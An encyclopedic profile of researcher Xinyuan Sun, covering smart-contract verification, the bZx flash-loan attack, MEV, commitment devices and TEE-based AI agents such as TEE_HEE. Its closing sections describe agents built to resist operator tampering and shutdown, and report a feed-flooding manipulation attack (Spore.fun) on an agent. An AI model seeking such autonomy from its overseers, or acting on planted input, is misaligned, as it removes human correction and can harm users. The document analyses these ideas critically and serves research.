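# Xinyuan Sun (sxysun), researcher on MEV, commitment devices and trusted hardware

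## Career: from philosophy and formal verification to Flashbots

Xinyuan Sun is a researcher on blockchains and AI agents who posts online as sxysun and signs some papers as Xyn Sun. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions such as posting, paying or negotiating. When two agents deal with each other on behalf of owners who have never met, each owner needs a reason to believe that the other's agent will do what it promised. Trading bots on blockchains have faced the same problem for years with large sums at stake, and Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, proposed using that experience to test how AI agents cooperate. Sun came to the subject from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should.

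### Education and CertiK

Most public information about Sun's early career comes from an *Ask the Expert* interview by CertiK, a company that audits blockchain software. The interview is undated, but Sun mentions an upcoming talk on 22 July 2021. Sun comes from Nanjing, lived in New York at the time, and has a dual degree in philosophy and computer science from a university that the interview does not name.

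Sun says that philosophy came before computer science. Sun became interested in the Polish logician Alfred Tarski's definition of truth for formal languages, which are languages with exact rules of grammar and interpretation. Sun later came across the term "formal language" again in computer science and took up the subject as a second degree.

After graduation Sun joined CertiK as a research engineer, partly out of admiration for its founders, Zhong Shao of Yale and Ronghui Gu of Columbia, both specialists in formal verification. Sun had been there a year at the time of the interview, so the job probably began around 2020. Sun worked on a compiler called DeepSEA, research papers, studies of attacks on financial contracts and a joint project with Ant Financial.

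### Proving contracts correct

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written when someone sends it a transaction. On Ethereum, the largest platform for smart contracts, a developer compiles the source code into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the network's computers execute, and uploads it. The uploaded program can hold and move money. Any attacker can try to exploit a mistake in it, because anyone can call the program, and the mistake is difficult to repair, because nobody can alter the bytecode. Losses have been large in decentralised finance (DeFi), where smart contracts serve as exchanges and lenders. Dave, Sjöberg and Sun (2021), in *Towards Verified Price Oracles for Decentralized Exchange Protocols*, counted at least 16 large DeFi hacks in 2020, with total losses of $196 million.

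Formal verification proves a statement about all of a program's possible inputs, not only the ones that have been tested. For example, a contract might hold a balance B and have a single method, which lets a caller withdraw an amount n of zero or more. The method checks that n is no larger than B, and if so, pays out n and records B − n as the new balance. The statement to prove is that the contract can never pay out more than it holds. If B is at least zero before a call, it is also at least zero afterward, because either n exceeds B and no money moves, or n is at most B and the new balance, B − n, is at least zero. Since the contract starts with a balance of at least zero, no sequence of calls can overdraw it. A proof assistant, such as the Coq system that Sun and co-authors used, checks every step of such an argument mechanically.

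In *Foundational Verification of Smart Contracts through Verified Compilation*, Dave, Britten and colleagues (2024) prove that a transfer in a token contract, which records how many units of a currency each user owns, leaves the sum of all balances unchanged. Their transfer method rejects a sender who has too few tokens, and also a sender who is the recipient. The second check can be easy to overlook, but the proof requires it because the code reads both balances before it writes either. Without it, if an owner of 100 tokens sent 30 to the same account, the code would set the balance to 70 and then to 130. This would create 30 tokens and make the theorem false.

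DeepSEA consists of a small programming language and a compiler that turns one source program into both Ethereum bytecode and a model that the developer can load into Coq. The compiler comes with a Coq proof that the bytecode behaves as the model does, so that proofs about the model also apply to the code the blockchain runs. The model uses unbounded integers, which are convenient for proofs, but Ethereum's integers have 256 bits and can overflow. DeepSEA therefore generates separate conditions that the developer must prove to rule overflow out. Ethereum also charges a fee, called gas, for each step of a computation, and an attacker can always make a run fail by supplying too little, so the compiler proof has to keep track of gas as well.

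The DeepSEA project had begun before Sun joined, with an earlier version that targeted operating system kernels. The 2021 price-oracle paper described the compiler proof as incomplete, and the 2024 paper presents the compiler as verified.

DeepSEA requires developers to write their contracts in a new language. SciviK (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a second system from the same period, works on contracts in Solidity, the language that most Ethereum developers already use. Developers state the desired properties as comments in the source code, and the tool translates the code and comments into logical conditions for automatic solvers to check. A person can use Coq to prove conditions that the solvers cannot settle.

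To demonstrate this, Lin and colleagues planted three bugs in a voting contract where users back their vote with a deposit. One line multiplied a voter's recorded stake by the new deposit instead of adding the two. According to the comment above the function, the stake must grow by the amount deposited, and the solver returned a counterexample. For the evaluation, they studied 167 projects that CertiK had audited, sorted the common security properties into six types, and specified 158 properties for 12 benchmark contracts and one working DeFi contract. The solvers proved 151 of these within two seconds. Five more needed manual changes to the translated program, and the last two took about 200 lines of Coq.

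SciviK's speed comes with less assurance, because a bug in its translation steps, the solvers or the compiler stage that produces the final bytecode could let a false result through. DeepSEA removes much of that reliance but requires more manual proof and a language that few developers know. Sun is an author on both papers and one of two equal first contributors to SciviK.

### Flash loans and price oracles

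Some DeFi contracts fail even though the code does what the programmer intended, because the financial reasoning behind it is wrong. Sun's other 2021 work, on automated market makers, dealt with this problem. These contracts hold reserves of two tokens and trade one for the other at a price set by a formula. In the most common design, a contract holding x of one token and y of the other keeps the product constant apart from fees, so x · y = k, and the price for a small trade is the ratio of the reserves. Other contracts read this price, for example to value a borrower's collateral. A contract that supplies prices in this way is called a price oracle.

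Anyone with enough money can move such a price by trading, and a flash loan supplies the money. It is a loan of almost any size that the borrower takes and repays within a single transaction. The price-oracle paper reconstructs an attack of 18 February 2020 on bZx, a lending protocol:

1. The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) from bZx.
2. With 900 ETH the attacker bought 155,994 sUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar, on the Kyber exchange, which pushed up Kyber's price for sUSD.
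3. With another 3,518 ETH the attacker bought 943,837 sUSD at a normal rate elsewhere.
4. bZx took its prices from Kyber and so overvalued sUSD. It lent the attacker 6,796 ETH against collateral of about 1.1 million sUSD.
5. The attacker repaid the 7,500 ETH and abandoned the collateral.

On these figures the attacker finished with 2,378 ETH, and bZx lost about $600,000.

Dave, Sjöberg and Sun responded with a theorem about what such manipulation costs. If R is the market maker's reserve of the token that the attacker pays in, and the attacker wants to raise the quoted price by a fraction ε, the cost is

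C(ε) = R · (√(1 + ε) + 1/√(1 + ε) − 2).

An attacker who doubles the price (ε = 1) in a pool with a $1 million reserve loses about $121,000. Raising the price by 10% costs only about $2,300. Other researchers had already derived the result by hand. The paper adds a Coq proof of a lower bound on the cost, extends the bound from real numbers to the integers that a contract uses, and connects it to the contract's code. It also proves that no series of trades can empty the reserves.

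The theorem gives the cost of an attack but does not rule one out. A lender that relies on the oracle must still ensure that an attacker can never earn more from a false price than it costs to produce. The formula also assumes an outside market deep enough that trades at the true price don't move it.

Sun presented the wider method in a talk, *Exploiting and Securing DeFi Projects with Formal Methods*, at EthCC, an annual Ethereum conference, on 22 July 2021. The abstract (Sun, 2021) describes automatically extracting a financial model from a project's contracts, then either searching it for exploits or proving that none exist, with flash-loan and price-oracle attacks as the two cases. Sun and co-authors had applied this approach to variants of most DeFi projects that then held over $20 million, and found known exploits as well as possible new flaws.

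### MEV and Flashbots

A correct contract with a sound financial model can still leave its users worse off, depending on the order their transactions run in. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available to whoever can order, insert or leave out blockchain transactions, often at other users' expense. On Ethereum, the block producer has this power because it collects pending transactions and arranges them into the next block.

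The constant-product formula is enough to show the effect. Suppose a market maker holds 100 ETH and $200,000 in a dollar token, and charges no fees. A user who orders $20,000 of ETH receives 9.09 ETH if the order runs first. A bot that sees the pending order can get its own $20,000 purchase in just before it (frontrunning). The bot then receives the 9.09 ETH, and its purchase raises the price, so the user receives only 7.58 ETH. The bot sells its ETH right after the user's purchase (backrunning) for about $23,607, a profit of about $3,600. Users can partly protect themselves by setting a minimum amount they will accept. The contract follows its formula at every step, so a proof that it does so would still hold.

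Flashbots is an organisation founded to study this problem. Columbia Engineering's *Alex Obadia*, a biography of one of its co-founders, describes it as a research and development organisation that works to reduce the harm MEV does on Ethereum and other blockchains. Its projects include SUAVE, a design for a shared platform for transaction ordering and auctions, which it introduced in *The Future of MEV is SUAVE*. Devcon's *sxysun*, the speaker page for the Ethereum conference in November 2024, gives Sun's role as "Research @ Flashbots" and lists a talk called "Conditional Recall". The slides for another of Sun's talks, *MEV and Credible Commitment Devices*, give the same affiliation.

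### Trusted hardware

Frontrunning depends on seeing an order before it runs, so one remedy is to process orders where nobody can read them. A trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel's SGX, is a protected area of a processor meant to stop anyone, even the machine's owner, from reading a program's data or altering its code.

Remote attestation lets outsiders check that their data is going to such an environment and that the right program is inside. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the hardware maker. An outsider checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with one computed from the published source code. If the signed attestation also contains an encryption key that the program generated inside the TEE, the outsider can use that key to send a message that only this program can read. A trader could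 submit an order this way without the machine's owner seeing it.

Attestation identifies the program but does not show whether it works well. A faulty auction program still produces a valid certificate, so the verification methods of Sun's CertiK years still matter. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a paper on selling secrets that Sun co-wrote, acknowledges that TEEs themselves are not perfectly secure and that attackers periodically break them. More recently, concern has shifted to people with physical access to the machine. A 2026 Flashbots newsletter points to Frieder Erdmann's analysis of physical attacks that undermine trust in attestation alone. Erdmann recommends additional, verifiable evidence of who has custody of the machine.

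### Affiliation and publication record

Sun moved from CertiK to Flashbots between July 2021, when Sun gave the EthCC talk as a CertiK engineer, and November 2023, when the cooperative AI paper listed a Flashbots email address. The exact date is not public.

Sources disagree about Sun's affiliation in early 2025. The version of *NDAI* dated 13 February 2025 marks "Xyn Sun" with the footnote for Pantera Capital, an investment firm, and lists only another author, Andrew Miller, under Flashbots. "Xyn Sun" is Xinyuan Sun, who signs the slides for *Intelligence Beyond Commitment Devices* as "Xinyuan Sun (Xyn)" of Flashbots research. The footnote could be a mistake, since the first author, Matt Stephenson, does work at Pantera and his name carries the same symbol. Sun could also have held a second post or changed jobs. In November 2024, Devcon gave Sun's affiliation as Flashbots, and the same month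 Flashbots' *The MEV Letter* listed sxysun as a co-author of an article on TEE_HEE, an AI agent that controls its own accounts.

Affiliation lines are weak evidence of employment. The DeepSEA paper of May 2024 still lists a CertiK address for Sun, half a year after the cooperative AI paper listed one at Flashbots. Flashbots is the better-supported affiliation up to the end of 2024. Sun's position during the rest of 2025 and in 2026 is not publicly documented.

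Publication databases need similar care, because other researchers share the name. One bibliography page, *Xinyuan Sun*, attributes at least 12 papers from 2016 to 2025 to a single person, including work on database software and data storage that has no visible connection to CertiK or Flashbots. It also lists a 2025 paper on MEV in batch auctions, which fits Sun's subject but is listed without an affiliation. "Conditional Recall", from October 2025, is a safer attribution because it shares its title with Sun's Devcon talk.

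## Commitment devices, from transaction ordering to cooperation between AIs

### Kim's box

A commitment device is anything that binds an agent to a future action. It is credible when the other agents know the binding will hold. In the slides for *MEV and Credible Commitment Devices*, Sun explains the idea with a character called Kim, who owns a box. Everyone knows that the box carries out whatever instructions Kim gives it.

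Kim and a friend, Don, play the prisoner's dilemma. In a version that fits Sun's totals, each gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets more than 2. Without the box, both defect. But before the game starts, Kim can instruct the box to cooperate if Don cooperates and to defect otherwise. Don now gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and so cooperates.

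A selfish Kim would instruct the box to cooperate only if Don also pays 1. Don then ends up with 1 either way, and Kim gets 3. If Don controls the box, the payoffs are reversed, so whoever commits first can take the whole gain from cooperating.

Sun next gives the box to a third person, the mediator, who collects the players' commitments and carries out the result. Kim and Don can get 1 each on their own, either of them can get 3 together with the mediator, and all three together can get 4. Don cannot get more than 1 of the 4, because Kim and the mediator could get 3 without him. The same is true of Kim, so the mediator gets 2, which is everything the box added. An equal split of 4/3 each would not last, because Kim and the mediator would have only 8/3 between them, less than the 3 they could get without Don. Sun concludes that "With MEV, the box is useless," since Kim and Don are no better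 off than before.

The calculation assumes that the players have only one box available. On Ethereum this is roughly true for about 12 seconds at a time, because a single builder, a specialist who assembles blocks, decides what goes into each one. Data on MEV fit the prediction fairly well. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (2026) covers 2.2 million transaction bundles that extracted $168.5 million from September 2024 to August 2025. The bots' owners paid $101.3 million of this to builders. For sandwich attacks, which combine frontrunning and backrunning, the builders' share was 95%. The figures show how bots and builders divide the money, but do not measure how much ordinary users gain from having a blockchain to trade on.

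### Blockchains and the speed of commitment

In *Intelligence Beyond Commitment Devices*, Sun defines a blockchain as a "permissionless credible commitment device", meaning that anyone can use it without approval. The definition has four parts: a state that records all settled commitments, a set of ways to construct new ones, a function that settles a list of commitments into a new state, and a block time. Users commit by sending transactions. The network enforces these commitments by running the contracts, and makes the result common knowledge by publishing it.

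Until the block is published, nothing binds the mediator, who can read the pending commitments and choose which to settle and in what order. Users also cannot make binding agreements with each other in time. For example, two traders with opposite orders would do better to trade with each other and take only the difference to a market maker, but they cannot arrange this within one block. Each trades against the market maker instead, and bots profit from both. Sun calls the value that agents lose or capture in such fast games MEV.

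Sun then argues more generally that every commitment device has a speed limit, that intelligent agents can interact faster than any such limit, and that some of these interactions will have bad outcomes. Sun concludes that MEV is the same problem as AI alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. This overstates the parallel. Sun shows that some interactions will be too fast for any given device to control, but assumes that people can already align most of the slower ones. Sun also leaves out the question of whether an AI system has learned the right goal, which doesn't arise for a trading bot because its goal of increasing its ether balance is known from the start.

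In the talk, Sun lists four possible remedies: slowing the agents down, speeding up commitments, finding another way to coordinate, and limiting the number of fast games. Sun favours the last and would use mainly privacy to achieve it.

### Mafia, moloch and monarch

Sun developed these ideas in talks and in personal working notes on HackMD, a site for sharing documents. Sun labelled the note on SUAVE a work in progress and not an official specification.

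In *This is MEV*, a talk at Devcon 2022, Sun proposed that the M in MEV should stand for three sources of value. Mafia extractable value comes from knowing another agent's private information, as in a sandwich attack. Moloch extractable value, named after a deity that demanded sacrifices, is what everyone loses by failing to coordinate. Sun's example is the race between trading firms for faster connections, which users pay for through worse prices. Monarch extractable value goes to whoever has the power to decide the outcome, such as a validator who determines a block's contents.

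Two of the three have exact definitions. If W(M) is total welfare under a mechanism M, W(M\*) is welfare under the best possible mechanism, and W(−M) is welfare without any coordinator, then

Moloch = W(M\*) − W(M) and Monarch = W(M) − W(−M).

The sum is W(M\*) − W(−M), which does not depend on M. In Kim's game it is 4 − 2 = 2. All of it becomes monarch value if the mediator brings about cooperation, and all of it is moloch value if the mediator fails. Sun aimed to reduce the mafia and moloch shares to zero and distribute the monarch share among the participants.

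The scheme separates wasted value from value that someone captures, and the two need different remedies. The scheme is harder to use for measurement, because nobody knows how much welfare the best possible mechanism would produce in a real market. The mafia share also depends on what each agent can find out about the others.

### SUAVE and programmable privacy

Flashbots designed SUAVE, the Single Unifying Auction for Value Expression, because block building was becoming concentrated. Five builders had produced 80% of Ethereum's blocks in the month before the announcement. In SUAVE, a user signs a "preference", a message that states a goal and releases a payment once someone achieves it. Agents called executors compete to achieve the goal. A network of builders then merges the encrypted preferences into blocks for many blockchains.

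Sun interpreted this design more abstractly. *Suavoma*, a set of reading notes on Sun's specification, summarises SUAVE as a permissionless credible commitment device that privately settles "higher-order commitments" for other commitment devices. *SUAVE, its contracts and higher order commitments* explains that these are commitments that refer to other players' commitments, such as "I cooperate if you commit to cooperating".

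The most general version is program equilibrium, a concept from game theory in which each player submits a program that can read the others' programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player might submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting something else, since the remaining copy would then defect. But a program that behaves the same way and has one extra space would fail the test, and checking programs' behavior instead of their text is much harder.

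Sun's note *Programmable Privacy* applies higher-order commitments to information. It defines information as programmably private if it is released only when the context in which someone wants to use it meets its owner's conditions. Suppose a trader is willing to reveal an order's size but fears frontrunning. A searcher, someone who runs bots to find MEV, promises to keep the trader's price from slipping by more than 1%, or else pay 1 ETH. The trader's commitment releases the size only to searchers who have made this promise. Sun distinguishes this from a weaker feature that many projects called by the same name, where users choose which details to reveal but cannot make that choice depend on what the recipient will do.

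The note is frank about the difficulties:

- Controlling information in advance requires an analysis of every program that might use it, including programs that use the output of other programs.
- Checking each use as it happens delays confirmation.
- Two commitments that each wait for the other may never finish. Sun suggests charging for computation and offering tested templates, which would also spare users from writing their own conditions.
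- Some facts are unknown or too costly to determine when an agent commits. An agent who waits can exploit an earlier commitment that has become outdated, so committing first can turn into a disadvantage.

*Suavoma* records two further objections to Sun's specification. First, a device can enforce only what it can observe. Two states could commit to destroying their nuclear weapons, but neither could be sure that the other had no secret ones. Second, a faster SUAVE would not end the race for speed, because someone could build a "SUAVE 2" with fewer validators and shorter delays. This objection follows from Sun's own argument about speed limits. The term stayed in use after the notes, and *SoK* (Benarroch, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) surveyed blockchain protocols that combine programmability with confidential data.

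Flashbots built part of the plan. Its *Toliman Overview* describes the second SUAVE test network as a sandbox for developers, which Flashbots hosted itself, and its *Announcing Our New SUAVE Testnet* adds that private computation ran in TEEs called Kettles. Flashbots then moved its block building to BuilderNet, an Ethereum network that also runs on TEEs and that Flashbots first operated with two other companies, Beaverbuild and Nethermind. According to *Migrating to BuilderNet*, Flashbots had stopped running centralised builders by 5 December 2024, apart from a few backups. BuilderNet pursues SUAVE's goal of decentralised block building but is much narrower than the shared market for all blockchains that Flashbots first announced.

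### Extracting value from batch auctions

*Maximal Extractable Value in Batch Auctions*, by Sun and four co-authors, examines how much a mediator can still do when the order of transactions no longer matters. It appeared at the 2025 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation. The full analysis is in an earlier preprint by Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Computation of Optimal MEV in Decentralized Exchanges*, which gives Sun's affiliation as Flashbots.

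A batch auction collects orders over a short period and settles them all at the same prices, so nobody can profit by going first. Each order states which token the user is selling, how much of it, and the lowest acceptable exchange rate. The exchange then calculates prices at which supply equals demand. Zhang and colleagues point out that the mediator can still change these prices by leaving out users' orders and inserting new ones, although many people had considered such auctions fundamentally less vulnerable to MEV.

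For example, suppose that ether trades at $2,000 elsewhere. One user offers 1 ETH for at least $1,900, and another offers $2,100 for at least 1 ETH. Both orders clear in full only at $2,100, so the seller makes $100 compared with the outside market. A mediator can drop the seller's order, insert an identical one and take the $100. The paper uses the same substitution in a proof. Whenever the selected orders form a cycle, in which each user sells what the next one wants, the mediator can find a profitable order in the cycle and replace that order with a copy.

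The main results concern how hard it is to compute the most profitable attack. If the orders form a Fisher market, in which buyers spend a common currency on goods, the mediator can compute it in almost linear time. For general markets, where each trader can sell any token to buy any other, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. It is also NP-hard for ordinary market makers that charge a fee. This gives users limited protection, because NP-hardness concerns finding the best possible attack in the worst case, and a mediator can still profit from a lesser attack.

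*Otter* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later showed how a batch exchange for two tokens could protect them. In its design, neither users nor builders can gain by misreporting what they want or by adding fake orders. Part of the tokens the exchange pays out goes to the community, for example to subsidise fees, so that no builder can capture the surplus. The design works only if the blockchain prevents builders from censoring orders and has room for every order. *Otter* also proves that if block space is finite and builders can censor, no useful exchange of this kind can give both users and a builder who also trades a reason to be honest. Improving the contract alone therefore cannot solve the problem. Builders remain powerful in practice, as the top two produced more than 85% of Ethereum's blocks in a measurement study that *Otter* cites.

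### The argument about cooperative AI

Sun and colleagues brought these problems to AI research in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, which they presented at a 2023 NeurIPS workshop on multi-agent security. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work together when their interests differ. Much of this research assumes that agents can commit to a program that others can read. Some learning algorithms, such as LOLA, also assume access to an opponent's learning parameters.

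Outside the laboratory, somebody has to enforce the commitment or certify that the agent really runs the program it shows. Companies may not want to publish their models' parameters, so they would probably ask a trusted mediator to certify them. An agent's owner could then bribe the mediator to certify false parameters, and no single opponent would have the evidence to prove it. The mediator could also collude with some of the agents, or use what it sees to act against them, as a block producer does when it frontruns an order. If agents stop trusting mediators and try to predict each other from behaviour alone, they lose some of the gains from cooperation.

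Cryptography can replace some of this trust. An operator can attach a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output. The authors put the overhead at 10 to 20 times the normal running time, but the figure comes from a 2022 preprint and applies to models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It is a poor guide to the overhead for the much larger models that people now use as agents. Monitoring agents and punishing cheating takes less computation, but it works only if the penalty exceeds the gain. The paper points to an incident on Ethereum in April 2023 in which a penalty smaller than the gain led to a loss of $20 million.

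The paper therefore proposes testing cooperation on blockchains, where attacks on mediators already happen. It is a position paper without experiments, so it identifies likely weaknesses but does not show that learning agents would exploit them. Blockchains are also an unusual setting because profits are easy to measure and most transactions are public and final. An agent that negotiates a contract for a company may have goals that are harder to state, and cheating may be harder to detect. So evidence from MEV is more useful for finding ways to attack a mediator than for predicting how often AI agents would cooperate.

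### The stop light game

An appendix to the paper illustrates the problem with two drivers, Column and Row, at a junction. Each can play Fast, Caution or Stop. A stop light acts as the mediator and draws one of four two-letter signals at random. The first letter stands for the action recommended to Column, and the second for the action recommended to Row.

| Signal | Probability | Column's payoff if both obey | Row's payoff if both obey | Column's payoff from playing Fast while Row obeys |
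|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS | 1/3 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| SF | 1/3 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| SC | 1/6 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| CS | 1/6 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

If both drivers obey the light, Column gets (7 + 2)/3 + (2 + 6)/6 = 4.33 on average, and so does Row. A driver who ignores the light gets 4.0 by always playing Fast, 3.68 by always playing Caution, and 3.0 by always playing Stop. No fixed action beats obeying the light, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a solution that common learning algorithms converge to.

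The equilibrium assumes that drivers decide whether to obey before they see the signal. Once Column sees CS, it knows Row will stop, so it can get 7 by playing Fast instead of 6 by playing Caution. If both drivers see the whole signal, Row also has a reason to disobey, because playing Fast against a cautious Column gives it 3 instead of 2.

A commitment device can fix this. Suppose each driver commits in advance to destroy more than 1 unit of value whenever they disobey the signal. The most a driver can gain by disobeying alone is 1, so both now follow it.

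The same device does not protect against a corrupt mediator. If the light always shows FS, Column gets 7 every round, which is 2.67 more than the average under an honest light. Column could bribe the mediator with anything up to that difference (the mediator's profit is about 2 in the paper). Row's payoff falls from 4.33 to 2. The penalty never applies because nobody disobeys, and Row cannot do better by changing its own move, since stopping is the best response to a driver who goes fast. Over many rounds Row could become suspicious, because an honest light would show FS ten times in a row only once in about 59,000 attempts. But FS is an ordinary signal in a single round, so the drivers would need proof that the light drew it from the agreed distribution.

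Reading each other's code is not enough either. In the paper's example, two cars inspect each other's programs before agreeing to follow the light. An owner could still gain by altering a car's sensors so that it mistakes CS for FS. The car would still run the program that the other car had approved, but on false input.

### Taking the question to AI researchers

Sun had been discussing these ideas with AI researchers for months before the paper appeared. On 7 May 2023 Sun spoke at a day of talks on crypto and AI at Zuzalu, a temporary community in Montenegro. The agenda, *From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol*, also lists Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, the alignment researchers Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI. Sun claimed in the talk's abstract that reducing the harm from MEV is the same problem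 as cooperative AI and a large part of alignment.

In a group discussion at Zuzalu, participants asked whether an AI agent could prove which "constitution", or set of written principles, it came from. Sun suggested putting a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the model on a blockchain. This would let others check that the model had not changed, but would not show how it was trained.

That summer Flashbots offered research grants to projects from a hackathon called augmenthack, with Sun as the contact. Sun suggested that applicants think of the experiment section of a paper, and entries did not have to be finished products. Sun said even simple grid-world games, in which agents move around a small simulated board, would be a decent start.

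Sun then helped organise a small, invitation-only workshop on commitment devices. In April 2024 the organisers announced a follow-up workshop, Agentic Markets, to be held at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

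## An AI agent with sole control of its accounts

### Teleport

In 2024 Sun moved from arguing that AI agents need commitment devices to building small ones. Teleport, a Flashbots [X] project, uses a TEE to let people lend out limited access to their accounts on X (formerly Twitter). According to the project's description, the owner creates a link that lets whoever holds it post once from the account. The owner can attach a rule in plain English, such as allowing only posts about cute cats, and a language model checks whether each proposed post follows it. A rule can also depend on outside events, so two friends could bet on a football match and give the winner one post on the loser's account.

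X doesn't offer apps a permission limited to a single post. An app that may post can also delete posts, unfollow people and change the profile photo. Teleport keeps this broad permission inside the TEE, where the program uses it for a single post, and remote attestation lets outsiders check which program is running. The link is a commitment device in the sense of Sun's earlier talks, because the winner of the bet doesn't have to rely on the loser to honour it. Teleport's developers called the project a first step towards interactions between many AI agents, and also "a provocative stunt" that nobody had audited.

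In *TEE-enabled Social Games*, Sun, MacArthur and colleagues describe using the prototype for a magic show livestreamed on YouTube. Volunteers gave the show's app permission to use their X accounts, and the app posted one tweet from each. An ordinary app could have kept the permissions and used them again. The team worried less about foreign governments than about the organisers being tempted to make one more post. A smart contract therefore kept count, and the program in the TEE would not use the same permission twice. But the program relied on an outside company for blockchain data, so false data could have given it the wrong count.

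The team says it needed a TEE because the alternatives required trusting whoever held the account's credentials. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but whoever computes the proof must hold the credentials and could steal them. Several parties could sometimes each hold a piece of the credentials, but users would then have to trust them not to collude. In the magic show, the volunteers still owned their accounts and could withdraw permission at any time. For uses with higher stakes, the team suggested handing the whole account to the TEE.

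### Andrew Miller

Andrew Miller, who posts as socrates1024, worked with Sun on Teleport and the magic show, and later on *NDAI*. On the Zero Knowledge podcast in 2024, Miller credited the Teleport demo especially to Sun and Ryan MacArthur, who had a grant from the Ethereum Foundation.

Miller first studied computer science as a graduate student at Central Florida, with a master's project on augmented reality, then became absorbed in Bitcoin and moved to the University of Maryland. Miller's research there included Hawk, an early design for smart contracts that handle private data. Miller also took part in the six-person ceremony that generated the starting parameters for Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private transactions. At the time of *Andrew Miller on TEEs, account delegation, research, and the early days* (Habibian, 2024), Miller was working on product at Teleport and was also associate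 director of the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3) and a board member of the Zcash Foundation.

Before Teleport, Miller had co-written *DelegaTEE*, a paper on the same idea of lending out accounts through TEEs. In the podcast interview, Miller acknowledged that such lending is controversial because it changes the account provider's rules. The same technique could, for example, create a market in votes that people are not supposed to sell.

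### The puppet problem

On 29 October 2024 Teleport and the AI company Nous Research launched TEE_HEE, an AI agent with its own X account and Ethereum wallet. Nous Research published the creators' explanation, *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, which credits ropirito, sxysun, socrates1024, karan4d, rpal_ and dillonrolnick.

The agent's creators start from a problem with earlier AI accounts. The best known was Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a large following on X, whose operators could copy its words into posts by hand. They may have done so faithfully, but they also held the password, so followers could not tell whether a person had written, changed or deleted something. A promise to forget the password would not have helped, because people cannot forget on purpose and nobody else could check that they had.

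Some evidence suggests that developers give in to this temptation. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) report that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and that others allegedly altered outputs to advertise tokens. They cite only posts on X, so the individual allegations are weakly supported, but any developer who holds the password could do the same.

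### Exclusive ownership and its proof

The creators' solution is "exclusive ownership", meaning that only the agent's program has access to the account. They compare the agent's model, memory and control program to a body, and its accounts to property. The body can be public as long as nobody can tamper with it, but the property also needs secrecy, because anyone who knows an account's password can use the account.

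The program generates the wallet's private key inside the TEE and never sends it out, so no person ever knows it. Sole control of the X account was harder to establish than sole control of the wallet, because TEE_HEE's developers had set up the account and knew its first password. The program had to take over the account and block the ways the developers could get back in.

Outsiders could check this through the attestation. Its fingerprint identifies the published code, which puts the X account's name into the certificate only after the transfer is complete. A valid certificate with the right fingerprint and the account's name therefore shows that the transfer took place.

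As with any attestation, someone still had to check that the code was sound, and the creators asked readers to audit it. Their post ends with links to the code and the fingerprint, but it still has "TODO" in place of the location of some other materials.

### What followers still had to trust

The largest gap was the language model. The agent's memory, control program and accounts were inside the TEE, but the program reached the model through an outside service, OpenRouter, which the creators said they trusted to run their queries faithfully. The attestation was good evidence that no developer could log in and post, but not that a language model had written the posts, since a dishonest service could have sent back anything, including text that a person had typed.

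Grigor and colleagues later built a partial remedy. Each decision by their trading agent comes with a notarised record of its encrypted exchange with the model's provider, so the person running the agent cannot invent or edit the model's answer. Decisions averaged 5.8 seconds with this method and 4.2 seconds when the exchange passed through a TEE instead. Users still have to trust the provider to run the model it advertises.

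TEE_HEE's operators could also switch off the single machine that the agent ran on. The agent's exclusive ownership of the account was meant to last seven days, after which the program would release the credentials to the operators so that they could recover the account or pass it to another AI.

The companies that provided the accounts could still interfere with them. X could suspend TEE_HEE as it could any other user, and a dishonest email provider could have tampered with the mailbox behind the account. The creators hoped that platforms such as X would eventually run part of their login systems inside TEEs, which would make it easy for agents to hold accounts there.

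### Control and autonomy

The creators conclude that an AI without an attestation of exclusive ownership is not an agent but "just a sophisticated puppet". This goes too far, because an agent can be free of interference without being able to prove it. Conversely, a program that posts a list of sentences its developer wrote in advance could own its account exclusively and carry a valid certificate. Anyone who read the code would notice this, but the certificate alone would not show it.

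*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey that Miller co-wrote, uses more careful terms. It calls an agent's ability to act on its own perception and learning "intelligence autonomy", and its resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown "execution autonomy". A wallet provides neither, but it gives an agent automation, meaning that the agent can make payments without a person approving each one.

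By this standard, the TEE added nothing to TEE_HEE's intelligence autonomy, which depended on the model. It gave the agent some execution autonomy by preventing the developers from tampering with the program or the account for a week, but they could still shut the agent down. TEE_HEE was also far from being a self-sovereign agent, which can pay for and extend its own operation without people. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Self-Sovereign Agent* and consider such agents a near-term possibility.

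Critics question whether more execution autonomy is desirable. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying agents on blockchains and in TEEs, and analysed ten recorded talks. Many of the interviewees and speakers valued such agents because no insider could manipulate them. But language models make mistakes, and hardware that stops a dishonest operator from interfering also stops an honest one from correcting a fault. A kill switch would solve this problem but restore the human control that the design was meant to remove.

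Attackers can also manipulate an agent through what it reads, even if its code is protected. One interviewee described an experiment called Spore.fun, in which attackers flooded an agent's X feed with messages about a token until the agent believed it owned that token. The attack would not have invalidated an attestation for the agent.

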